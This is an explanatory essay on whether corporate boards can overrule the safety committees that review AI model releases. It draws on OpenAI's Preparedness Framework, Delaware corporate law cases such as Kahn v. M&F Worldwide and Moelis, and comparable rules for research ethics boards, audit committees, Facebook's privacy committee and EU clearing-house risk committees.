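# Board Power to Overrule Safety Committees in Companies and AI Labs

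## Who can overrule whom: boards, safety committees and two kinds of veto

Companies that work with serious hazards often have a committee that judges whether a product or activity is safe enough to go ahead. The board of directors, which has final legal authority over the company, can usually overrule the committee. AI companies have adopted versions of this structure in which specialists assess a new model before release, executives decide whether to release it, and directors may intervene. How much the specialists' judgement counts depends on whether the people above them can only block a release the specialists approved, or can also allow one they rejected.

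On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published rules for dealing with extreme risks from its models. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) reported that the board had gained "veto power" over Sam Altman, the chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that directors could hold back a model even if the company's leaders had deemed it safe. A day later, Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) described a broader power to "reverse safety decisions". That description is closer to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), under which the board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action", including a decision not to release a model.

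So the phrase covered two powers. A *veto of a release* stops something approved at a lower level, while an *override of a refusal* allows something a safety committee has refused. In ordinary speech a veto only stops things, so someone who hears that a board has a veto over risky AI will expect an extra safeguard, even if the power is an override, which removes one. A release needs the consent of both bodies if the board holds only the veto, but the board's consent is enough if it can override refusals.

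### Who appoints whom

Shareholders elect the board of an ordinary company and can usually vote its members out. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors often choose their own successors. The board selects the chief executive and finds a new one when necessary. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists this among the key functions of boards in its principles of corporate governance. The chief executive and the other executives form the management, which runs the company under the board.

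On paper, a board can dismiss those below it, but in practice it can meet resistance. OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, yet by the time the new rules appeared he was back in his post and most of those directors had left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* described the new directors, who could now overrule Altman, as "big fans" of his.

There are several kinds of safety committee, and who appoints the members matters more than what the committee is called. A *board committee* is a group of directors to whom the board has delegated some of its work. The board chooses the members and can replace them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is one; Paul Christiano, who once led the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), joined it in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official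 to its board* (2026).

A *management committee* consists of executives or staff whom the chief executive can appoint and remove. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is one. Under the 2023 rules, the company's leadership chose the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board, and could make decisions without the SAG. OpenAI's later *Preparedness Framework* kept the group advisory. It recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects them, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the result. The "Frontier AI Governance Board" at G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is also a management committee, despite its name. Its members are four company officers, including the head of technology risk and the general counsel, according to the company's own description, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

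An *outside advisory panel* consists of people from outside the company, which invites them and can usually end the arrangement. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it, amid protests over some of its members. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) include this case among the failures they try to learn from in *How to design an AI ethics board*.

### Four arrangements

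Whoever sits on the committee, the rules can give its conclusion more or less force.

| Arrangement | The committee says yes | The committee says no |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Management decides, and may still hold the release back | Management may release anyway |
| Decision subject to reversal | The release goes ahead unless the board stops it | The release stops unless the board lifts the refusal |
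| One-way veto | The board reviews the release again and may stop it | The refusal stands, and the board may not lift it |
| Binding refusal | No second safety review follows, and management may release | The refusal stands, and nobody in the company may lift it |

If a safety committee only advises, management can decline its advice without needing the power to override it. A committee whose decisions can be reversed has more influence, because its refusal to approve a release stands until someone reverses it, and the people who want the release must ask for that reversal. This arrangement gives the board both a veto and the power to override.

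Under a one-way veto, the board may add a stop but may not lift one, so every release has to pass two reviews. A binding refusal also prevents the board from lifting the committee's stop, but there is no second safety review. Management can still drop a product for any other reason. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) bases its model of a binding refusal on rocket launches, where the launch team polls every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, without the engineer who gives it having to persuade anyone first.

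Under any of the four, a refusal may be temporary. The developers can fix the fault and ask again, and even a committee that cannot be overruled can change its mind.

Rules can also fall between these types by making an override possible but hard. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a contract might let a company's directors overturn a committee's decision only if they reach the same voting majority as the committee did. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national effort to build AI with general human-level abilities, would make it hard to restart training after a halt. Any worried member of staff could trigger an initial halt, and longer pauses would need sign-off from increasingly senior people. The board could let training resume only after the technical teams presented it with a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that continuing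 would not pose intolerable risks.

### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the direction of the power matters. Suppose a company proposes 100 releases, of which 10 are dangerous. Its safety committee refuses 8 of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 10 of the 90 safe ones.

If the board can lift refusals and lifts 9 of the 18 at random, it releases, on average, 4 dangerous products and 5 safe ones. With the 2 dangerous products that the committee missed, 6 reach the public. If the board can only add stops, and it catches one of the 2 that the committee missed, then 1 dangerous product reaches the public, but the company recovers none of the safe ones that the committee refused.

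| Rule | Dangerous releases that get out | Safe releases that get out |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's decisions stand | 2 | 80 |
| The board lifts half of all refusals | 6 | 85 |
| The board can only add stops, and catches one | 1 | 80 |

The example leaves out the best argument for overrides, which is that a board may be able to tell which refusals are mistaken. A well-informed board might overturn only the 10 mistaken ones. All 90 safe releases would then go out, and the number of dangerous releases would stay at 2.

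Whether the board should override the committee depends on how well it can tell mistaken refusals from correct ones. Suppose it overturns a share *s* of the 10 mistaken refusals and a share *d* of the 8 correct ones. It then allows 10*s* safe releases and 8*d* dangerous ones. If a dangerous release does *H* times as much harm as a safe release does good, overriding is worthwhile only when 10*s* is greater than 8*dH*, or when *s*/*d* is greater than 0.8*H*. A board that overturns both kinds of refusal at the same rate does more good than harm only if *H* is below 1.25. If *H* is 1,000, the board must be more than 800 times as likely to overturn a mistaken refusal as a correct one. An ordinary board could meet that condition for a product whose worst failure leads to a refund, but it is hard to see how directors could show that they had met it for a catastrophic hazard.

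In the 1980s, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general form of this trade-off by comparing hierarchies, where a project needs everyone's approval, with polyarchies, where one approval is enough. Hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) restates the result. Which does better depends on the relative harm of the two errors, a point that *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) also takes from their work. In this sense, a one-way veto is a hierarchy, while a board that can lift refusals but never reviews the committee's approvals creates a polyarchy.

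The numbers rest on other simplifications. A mistaken refusal counts as a lost product, though it may only be a delay. The board that adds stops never blocks anything safe, which is implausible. The committee is also assumed to judge in the same way whether or not anyone can overrule it.

### Design choices behind a refusal

A rule about the last word is only one of the things that decide whether a refusal holds. Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an AI ethics board into five questions: what its responsibilities are, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it gets. (Their "ethics board" is a safety or ethics committee, not a board of directors.)

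A safety committee's possible responsibilities range from advising the directors to interpreting the company's ethical principles and hearing from whistleblowers. Most of these produce advice. Who can overrule whom becomes a pressing question when the committee reviews particular releases, or when it assesses their risks and can delay them.

Legally, a safety committee can be part of the company or a separate body that works for it under a contract. An internal committee gets information more easily and understands how the company works. But senior management or the directors can disband it at any time, its members have little protection if they become unpopular, and Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make its decisions legally binding. A contract can bind the company to an external body's decisions, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring a refusal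 is liability for breach of contract, so a company willing to pay can still go ahead.

A 2023 paper identified only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram, not on whether Meta may launch a product. Its structure shows how much work it takes to make a board independent of a company. Meta pays money into a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members, but Meta still appoints the trustees.

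A company that cannot overturn a safety committee's refusal may still be able to replace the members who made it. Schuett and colleagues would let the committee choose its own future members. They would allow members to be removed only for a special reason and by a special majority, never for the substance of a decision.

Voting rules can settle the outcome. If the required majority or quorum is too high, the committee may fail to reach a decision. Deadlock then stops a release that needs the committee's approval, but allows a release that goes ahead by default unless the committee objects. OpenAI's 2023 rules addressed this by letting leadership act without the SAG, so the SAG could not "filibuster".

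A safety committee's resources include money and, more importantly, information. A company can withhold facts from the committee, deliver them late or bury them in long documents. The committee won't block a plan over a danger it doesn't know about, so it needs its own sources, such as trusted employees or outside auditors.

A committee without legal force still has some leverage because it can publish its view or its members can resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics panel at Axon, which makes tasers, publicly resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the panel. The resignations embarrassed Axon, but they also effectively ended the panel.

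### Where the last word should lie

People who accept all of this still disagree about who should decide, largely because they have different views on how well a board would use an override and how well anyone inside a company can resist pressure to release.

One view, which underlies the OECD's principles, is that an accountable board should have final control. Under those principles, committees monitor and advise, but the full board, which answers to the company and its shareholders, remains responsible unless the law provides otherwise.

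Another view is that a safety committee must be able to bind the board, because directors feel the same commercial pressure that the committee exists to resist. Schuett and colleagues think binding powers would probably make a committee more effective and the company's commitment more credible, but they expect many companies to oppose the idea.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the power to stop a release to a supervisor outside the company, whom the laboratory does not pay directly and cannot dismiss. In *AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board*, Toner and McCauley (2024), two former OpenAI directors, also reject self-government by AI companies.

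Outside authorities can also hesitate to use their powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They also concede that a supervisor may depend on the company for information. The first step they propose is therefore modest, and a laboratory could take it without a contract or a new law. The laboratory would publish a map of who holds each power to stop, who can override that person, and which body must be told of an override.

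## What corporate law lets a board delegate and take back

A company cannot give its safety committee more power than corporate law allows. In Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and most large US companies are incorporated, section 141(a) of the *General Corporation Law* has the board manage the business or direct those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter is the founding document that a company files with the state. Once a company has shareholders, changing the charter ordinarily takes both a board resolution and a shareholder vote.

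Directors need only direct the business, so they can leave most decisions to management. A board can instruct its executives not to release a product until a group of staff scientists has approved it. But the scientists' power then rests on that instruction, which the board can change at any time.

### Creating a committee

Section 141(c) lets a board go further and delegate its own authority to a committee by passing a resolution that creates the committee and names its members. One member is enough, but every member must be a director, so a panel of staff or outside experts can't hold the board's power under this section. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold that power, but the staff of its Safety Advisory Group can't.

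The resolution or the company's bylaws (its internal rules) set the limits of the committee's power. A board might ask a safety committee only to study releases and report back, or give it the final decision on each one. Within those limits, the committee acts with the full authority of the board. For companies formed since July 1996, the statute bars a committee from changing the bylaws or acting on matters, such as mergers, that legally require a shareholder vote. Older companies may face a longer list of exclusions. Neither list includes product releases, so a board may delegate those decisions entirely.

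### Taking the power back

A board can also pass a second resolution that narrows the committee's remit, changes its members or dissolves it. The statute doesn't list these steps individually, but they follow from the board's continuing authority over the business and its power to designate committees. The board can also reverse particular decisions. *Understanding Executive Committees in Delaware Corporations*, a guide from a firm that sets up companies, notes that the full board can overrule an executive committee's actions.

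A board may need only a few votes to dissolve a safety committee. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a meeting, and three of them can dissolve the committee.

A company can make it harder for its board to lift a safety committee's refusal by requiring, say, seven votes out of nine. The rule is more secure in the charter, which directors can't rewrite alone, than in the bylaws. Many charters let directors amend the bylaws, so a simple majority might first repeal the rule and then lift the refusal. A charter can also give the directors responsible for safety more than one vote each, on the board and on its committees.

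A director who refuses to approve a release is better protected than an employee who does the same. The board can take the director off the committee, but ordinarily only shareholders can remove the director from the board. They can do so without giving a reason, unless the directors serve staggered terms, in which case shareholders need cause by default. The director therefore keeps a vote when the full board considers the release.

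If a committee has approved a release and the company has signed contracts with customers, those contracts bind the company because the committee acted with the board's authority. The board can halt further sales, but the company may owe damages, and nobody can recall a model whose files are already on other people's computers. A refusal seldom gives outsiders a claim for damages, and the board can lift it immediately with nothing to undo. A committee that the board can overrule is therefore weakest when it refuses a release, which is when a company would want a safety committee.

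### Nonprofit parents

OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a nonstock corporation, so it has no shareholders. Section 141(j) applies the same rules to nonstock corporations, with "members" in place of "stockholders", but lets their charters arrange management differently. A nonprofit's charter could therefore create a safety committee that the rest of the board may not overrule. Without such a provision, the board can reshape or dissolve its committees as usual. If the directors also choose their own successors, no shareholders can vote them out for such a decision, although state attorneys general supervise charities.

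A parent's committee is also limited to the powers of its own board, so Section 141(c) doesn't let a nonprofit's committee give orders to a separate for-profit company. Authority to halt that company's releases has to come from somewhere else, such as a contract or the company's own charter, which is why the wording of OpenAI's charter clause on safety matters.

### Committees that can say no to a controlling shareholder

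Delaware courts have long dealt with one kind of committee whose refusal matters, the *special committee* of independent directors. A company can form one when a controlling shareholder wants to buy out the other investors, because the directors who must approve the price may owe their seats to that shareholder. The committee negotiates the deal and can reject it if necessary.

Doing this properly leads to more lenient review in court. Judges ordinarily apply the *business judgment rule*, under which they don't second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest. They apply *entire fairness* instead when a controller makes a deal with its own company, and the defendants must then prove that both the process and the price were fair.

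The leading case is *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp*. Ronald Perelman's firm owned 43 per cent of M&F Worldwide and in June 2011 offered $24 a share for the rest. From the start, it promised not to proceed unless both a special committee and holders of a majority of the other shares approved. The committee negotiated, the price rose to $25, and holders of 65 per cent of the other shares voted in favour. Some shareholders sued. Holland (2014) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that the business judgment rule applied because Perelman's firm had given up its power to dictate the result. The court required, among other conditions, that the committee be able "to say no definitively".

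The board's resolution had given the committee a one-way veto. It barred the directors from approving the deal without the committee's favourable recommendation, but any final agreement still needed the board's approval. The directors could in principle have repealed the resolution, but that would have broken the controller's public promise, and the defendants would have lost their lenient review. The committee's refusal would therefore probably have held.

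The advance promise also changed the bargaining. A controller who can bypass a committee can offer it a low price and wait. Perelman's firm had given up that option, and it had said that a refusal would not harm its future relations with the company. The committee had its own lawyers and chose its own financial adviser after interviewing four candidates, so it didn't depend on the buyer's figures. It could negotiate the terms of the deal as well as accept or reject it. A safety committee with equivalent powers could commission its own tests and demand changes to a product before deciding whether to approve it.

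The court was less demanding about independence. One director had stepped down from the committee at the outset over possible conflicts. Of those who remained, one had been Perelman's business partner, another's law firm had recently earned $200,000 from companies linked to Perelman, and a third's firm had earned $100,000. Holland accepted all three as independent because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the ties mattered enough to each director to affect their judgement. Social acquaintance and past dealings alone were not enough. By this standard, a safety committee made up of the chief executive's friends and former colleagues could still count as independent.

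#### The Match decision and the 2025 statute

In April 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court tightened these rules in a case about the dating company Match Group and its separation from its parent, IAC. The court confirmed that a controller needs both the committee and the minority vote to obtain business judgment review of any deal that gives it a special benefit, not only a buyout. It also held that every member of the committee must be independent, not just a majority.

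The state legislature loosened these requirements less than a year later. Under the amended section 144 of the Delaware Code, a buyout that takes a company private still needs both protections to qualify for the safe harbour, but other deals with a controller need only one. The committee must have at least two members, all of whom the board has determined to be disinterested, and a majority of its disinterested members must approve the deal. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence tests, the law presumes that the director is disinterested, and a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise.

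To use the committee route, a controller must still give the committee authority to reject the deal, a condition now written into the statute. But the other routes weaken that authority. Outside a buyout, the wording appears to let a controller whose proposal the committee has rejected seek the approval of disinterested shareholders instead, or go ahead and defend the deal as fair. The controller in the M&F Worldwide case had given up such options in advance.

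Special committees are only a partial model for safety committees. Directors respect a special committee's refusal partly because defying it makes a lawsuit much harder for them to win. No equivalent Delaware doctrine gives a board more lenient review in court for promising to respect a safety committee. A company would need other reasons to make that promise and another way to make it binding.

### Binding the board by charter or contract

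The charter is the most secure place for such a promise. Section 141(a) allows it to assign the board's powers to other people, who also take on the duties that go with those powers. A charter could in principle bar the release of any model above a certain level of risk without the consent of a named safety body. But it can't override the statute's mandatory rules, including those on shareholders' right to remove directors.

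There has been a long dispute over whether an ordinary contract can do the same. In 2014, the day before its shares began trading publicly, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his written consent before taking any of eighteen kinds of action. The agreement also gave his nominees a proportionate share of the seats on every board committee. A pension fund that owned shares sued nine years later.

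In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, decided in Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, Laster (2024) struck down the consent rights and several other terms. The company had argued that every contract restricts a board, as when a board agrees to buy from only one supplier. Laster distinguished commercial bargains from arrangements about who runs the company. This agreement fell into the second group because it was with an insider, had no underlying commercial deal, bound the directors themselves and gave them no way to end it. Such an arrangement was invalid if it substantially prevented directors from using their own judgement about management.

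Laster gave no weight to the fact that the founder could only block decisions, not make them. He quoted the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge, who wrote that "the power to review is the power to decide." Eighteen vetoes would give the founder the same kind of authority over the board that a board has over its managers. The committee clause also failed, because choosing a committee's members is the board's job. Yet Laster accepted that the company could have put most of these terms in its charter, or attached them to a new class of preferred stock, perhaps a single "golden share". Using the charter matters because its provisions are easier for investors to see and for courts to review.

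Companies had come to rely on agreements like this one, and the legislature quickly changed the law. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company contract with current or prospective shareholders to restrict its own actions or to require someone's consent before it acts, despite section 141(a). The contract's terms must be ones that a charter could lawfully contain. The section did not apply to lawsuits already pending when it took effect, so the Moelis appeal went on under the old law.

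In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling on timing grounds, without deciding whether the contract had violated section 141(a). Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) explains that the court distinguished *void* acts, which a company could not lawfully perform in any way, from *voidable* ones, which it could have performed by the proper method. A void act has no effect however late the challenge comes, while a voidable act stands unless someone successfully challenges it in time. Because the company could have adopted the founder's rights lawfully, they were voidable at most, and the pension fund had sued years too late.

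In *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (May 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to an insurance brokerage's agreement with its early owners. The shareholder conceded that her general challenge to the agreement came too late. She argued that she had also challenged its use in practice, but she had not alleged that the owners ever exercised their consent rights. A challenge to a particular use may therefore remain possible after the time for challenging the clause itself has run out.

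Under section 122(18), an AI company could promise an investor that it will not release a model without the consent of a named safety body. A board that overrode the body's refusal would then be breaking a contract. However, the investor could waive the promise, and would often profit from the release. Section 122(18) does not cover a contract with an outside evaluator who holds no shares, so that contract would have to be valid under section 141(a). If it covered only dangerous releases, paid for a real service and let the company end it by giving notice, it would look much more like a commercial bargain than the Moelis agreement did, but no ruling described here settles whether it would be valid.

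These disputes also produced two compromises that a safety rule could copy. After it was sued, BRP arranged that it could act without the early owners' consent if its independent directors agreed unanimously and in good faith that the action was in the best interest of the company and its shareholders. Goosehead, an insurance agency, settled a similar case by letting its board act without its founding owners' consent if the directors reasonably determined that their legal duties required it, normally after giving the owners notice and a hearing. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, approved that settlement in June and noted that the owners could still challenge in court whether the board's determination was reasonable. In a safety rule, a clause like Goosehead's would be hard for a board to satisfy, since directors could rarely show that their duties compelled them to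 launch a product.

### The duty to watch for danger

So far the law has mostly protected the board's freedom to decide, but it also imposes a duty to pay attention. That duty comes from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after breaking rules on payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed the violations. The Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need, and that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make them liable. Under later rulings, directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to create a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides.

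The Delaware Supreme Court applied this to product safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria from Blue Bell Creameries. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings, but the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure requiring managers to report such warnings to the directors. The company pointed out that food regulations applied to it and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court found this insufficient for a company that made only ice cream, for which food safety was "mission critical", and let the case proceed. The parties later settled. Boeing's shareholders relied on the same precedent after the 737 MAX crashes.

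An AI company whose directors never asked about the dangers of its models could face a similar claim, at least where those dangers involved breaking the law. The duty therefore gives boards a reason to create safety committees and read their reports, but much less reason to obey the committees.

Suppose a safety committee refuses a release and sends the board a report explaining why. If the directors don't read the report, a court may infer that they knowingly neglected their duty, which is bad faith. If they discuss it for an afternoon, hear management's reply and approve the release, they have made a business judgement. If the release proves disastrous, shareholders would have to show at least gross negligence, and most large companies' charters protect directors from paying damages even for that, though charters can't excuse bad faith. Directors are therefore safer if they override the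 committee and record their discussion in the minutes than if they ignore its warning, even if both lead to the same accident.

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code adds to this protection. Directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, committees or experts chosen with reasonable care. A board that rejects its safety committee's advice can't claim to have relied on it, but the board can commission a second opinion and rely on that. This gives directors who want to release a product a legal incentive to find a reputable expert who disagrees with the committee.

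The one firm limit is that directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, even if they expect the profit to exceed the penalty. A committee's refusal is therefore much harder to override when it is based on a legal safety requirement than when it is based on the committee's own estimate of danger. Delaware judges have been reluctant to treat taking a large business risk as, by itself, a failure of oversight. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages.

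### Who answers for an override

Defenders of final board control can reasonably argue that someone has to balance safety against the company's other obligations, and that shareholders and courts need to know whom to hold accountable. If a committee could bind the board, directors might blame it for a lost product, while the committee would answer to nobody for refusing too much. The Moelis ruling involved a similar concern, that a person with a veto over almost everything could control a company in place of its directors.

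That case concerned eighteen vetoes, but a safety committee needs only one. The board would still choose the strategy, the budget and the chief executive, and it could still be held responsible for how it set up and funded the committee. If the charter gave the committee the final decision on dangerous releases, the board's duties on that subject would pass to the committee along with the power, so someone would still be responsible for those decisions.

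Having one responsible body also does less to prevent accidents than one might expect. In suits like the 1996 Caremark case, shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company, and people injured by its product must bring their own claims. Few of these suits end in a judgment against directors, and the judge in Caremark thought the theory was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win on. When directors settle, insurers often pay, and section 145 lets companies insure directors even against liabilities that the companies couldn't lawfully reimburse.

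Directors also care about their reputations, and a lawsuit can force a company to disclose embarrassing records. These pressures may improve a board's habits over many small decisions. But nothing can be recovered through a Caremark claim until the company has suffered a loss, and by then the committee's warning has already failed to stop the release. The prospect of paying later might make the next board more careful about contaminated ice cream, but no director or insurer could pay for the harm from a hazard that could kill thousands of people. The threat of liability therefore can't substitute for a refusal that binds the board before release.

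## Rules that protect a committee's refusal

Corporate law usually lets a board overrule its own safety committee's refusal, but in some fields a statute, a regulator's order or a licence limits this power. The strictest rule covers committees that review research on people. Other rules give a committee control over its experts, make its members hard to remove, or let managers overrule it as long as they tell someone. Under the weakest rules, the committee can only advise.

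| Committee | Who chooses its members | Who can overrule it | Who learns of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics board | The US rule doesn't say; usually the institution | Nobody in the institution can lift a refusal | Federal officials, if the breach is serious or continuing |
| Audit committee of a listed US company | The board, from its independent directors | The full board can take over the committee's work only if every director is independent | The stock exchange, as a breach of its listing rules |
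| Facebook's privacy committee | The board, from people whom an independent nominating committee recommends | It has no power to refuse a product | No override to report, but the regulator can see the company's privacy decisions |
| Clearing house's risk committee | The clearing house, under its own election procedure | The board | Two regulators and the committee itself |
| Review committee at an older US nuclear plant | The plant manager | The plant manager | A higher body, in writing |
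| Data monitoring committee in a clinical trial | The trial's sponsor | The sponsor | The drug regulator, if the sponsor follows its advice |

### A refusal that the institution can't lift

US universities and hospitals have *institutional review boards* (IRBs), which decide whether studies on people are ethical. The US health department's (HHS) *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) covers research that the federal government conducts or supports. Under section 112 (45 CFR 46.112), an institution's officials may reject a study that the IRB approved, but they may not approve one that lacks an IRB's approval. eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution* uses the same wording for research regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

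An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest in a study may not take part in reviewing it. At a full meeting, a study needs approval from a majority of the members present, so a tie stops it. The IRB must give written reasons for a refusal and let the researcher respond. A single experienced reviewer can approve some low-risk studies, but only a full meeting can refuse them, which protects researchers from one overcautious reviewer.

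The IRB can also suspend an approved study if the researchers break its conditions or the study is associated with unexpected serious harm. It must promptly report the suspension and its reasons to the institution and to the head of the federal department concerned. Institutions must have procedures for reporting serious or continuing breaches of the IRB's decisions to federal officials. The government can withdraw its funding.

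The rule protects an IRB's decision much better than it protects the members who make it. It doesn't specify who appoints or removes them, so an institution that dislikes a refusal may be able to choose a more agreeable board for the next study. However, the institution must keep a list of members' ties to it and minutes that record the votes, and federal officials can inspect both.

The wording may leave another gap because it requires approval by "an IRB" without specifying which one. An institution can rely on another institution's board, so it might take a rejected study there. For most federally supported studies at several US sites, however, a single IRB reviews the work. The federal department either names that board or decides whether to accept the lead institution's choice.

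### Control over the experts

An outside auditor who won't approve a company's accounts faces some of the same pressure as a safety committee that won't approve a release. Until 2002, managers at many US companies in effect hired, paid and dismissed the auditor. After several large accounting scandals, Congress changed this in section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*. The section makes a listed company's audit committee "directly responsible" for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for resolving disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting.

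Every member of a listed company's audit committee must be an independent director who takes no consulting fees from the company. The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them what the committee considers appropriate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, considered limiting this spending when it wrote the detailed rules, but decided against it. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) also requires companies to cover the committee's ordinary running costs, because a committee that has to ask management for money is easier to obstruct. The committee must also set up a way for employees to report accounting concerns anonymously, so that it doesn't depend on managers to report their own misconduct.

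A board can't avoid these rules by dissolving the committee. If a listed company has no audit committee, the whole board counts as the audit committee, and every director must then meet the independence test. A chief executive who sits on the board would fail that test. Most boards therefore can't simply take back the committee's powers, though Delaware law would otherwise allow it.

The audit committee can issue a binding refusal on one subject, the non-audit services a company buys from its auditor. The auditor may sell permitted services, such as tax advice, only if the committee approves them, normally in advance. If the committee refuses, the auditor would break the law by doing the work, even if the other directors wanted it.

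But section 301 doesn't address the removal of committee members, so a board can replace them with other independent directors who may ask fewer questions. A stock exchange must delist a company that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the fault when given a chance. Companies must also report their own breaches. Mondaq's *Nasdaq Joins NYSE in Requiring Prompt Notification of Any Noncompliance* describes the New York Stock Exchange's rule, under which the chief executive must promptly notify the exchange in writing once any executive officer learns of a breach of its governance rules. These requirements don't apply to companies whose shares aren't listed.

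### Members who are hard to remove

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, tried to protect committee members at Facebook from removal. In July 2019 it announced a settlement over claims that the company had broken a 2012 privacy order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to create a privacy committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was also its controlling shareholder, so under ordinary rules he could have voted out any director who opposed him.

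The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) barred Facebook's board from appointing or removing members of its privacy committee without a favourable recommendation from a separate nominating committee of independent directors. It also required Facebook to change its charter so that shareholders need two-thirds of the voting power to remove a member from the board for good-faith work on the privacy committee. Zuckerberg controlled less than that, according to *In re Facebook, Inc* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019), the statement of the three commissioners who supported the settlement.

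A controlling shareholder could try to get around such a rule by finding another reason for the dismissal. The charter change therefore also requires a two-thirds vote for any dismissal meant to evade the rule. Facebook may not alter the provision while the order lasts, which is at least 20 years.

The protection covers a director's removal but not re-election, so a controlling shareholder can wait for the director's term to end and then withhold votes. The nominating committee would still have to recommend any replacement the board put forward. That committee also judges which directors count as independent, but the order doesn't say who appoints its members.

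The privacy committee can't refuse a product, although the company must carry out a privacy review before it launches anything new and record whether the reviewers approved or rejected it. The committee must approve the choice of the compliance officers who run the privacy programme and of the outside assessor who checks it, and the company can't remove any of them without a majority vote of the committee. The committee also meets the assessor every quarter without managers present. So the order mainly protects the people who would notice a problem and report it.

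Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and a false certification could bring civil or criminal penalties. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can ask a court for a penalty above $5 billion. Two commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it left Zuckerberg with too much power over the board. Simons and colleagues replied that the FTC would probably not have won any change in governance at trial, because it could not show that Facebook's board structure was illegal. The committee exists because the company agreed to it to settle the case.

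### Overrides that someone must report

A weaker rule lets the board overrule the committee but requires the board to tell someone else. European law does this for clearing houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers of financial contracts and have to pay if one side defaults. A clearing house that misjudges its risks can pass heavy losses on to the banks that use it.

Article 28 of the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) requires each clearing house to have a risk committee. The committee's members represent the banks and brokers that clear trades there, their clients, and the independent directors, according to *Article 28 Risk Committee* from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). No group may have a majority, and an independent director chairs the committee. The clearing house writes the membership criteria and the election procedure, and the article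 has no rule on removing members.

The committee advises the board on matters such as a significant change to the risk model or a decision to clear a new kind of contract. The board may reject the advice, but it must then promptly inform ESMA, the national regulator and the committee, and explain its decision. An earlier version of the article required the board only to notify the national regulator. Members must generally keep the committee's business confidential, but any member may now also tell the regulator that the board hasn't followed the advice. This matters when a board claims to have accepted a recommendation but has carried out only the easier parts.

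Failing to report can itself be an offence. EU Monitor's *Infringements relating to organisational requirements or conflicts of interest* lists failure to inform ESMA promptly as a separate infringement for "Tier 2" clearing houses, which are based outside the EU but important to its financial system.

A reporting duty lets the board make the final decision but requires it to give its reason to a regulator who may understand the subject. The board risks little if the committee has made an obvious mistake, but more if its own real reason is money, because the regulator can ask awkward questions or use its other powers. If the regulator can tell the two cases apart, the duty should discourage boards from overruling correct refusals more than from overruling mistaken ones.

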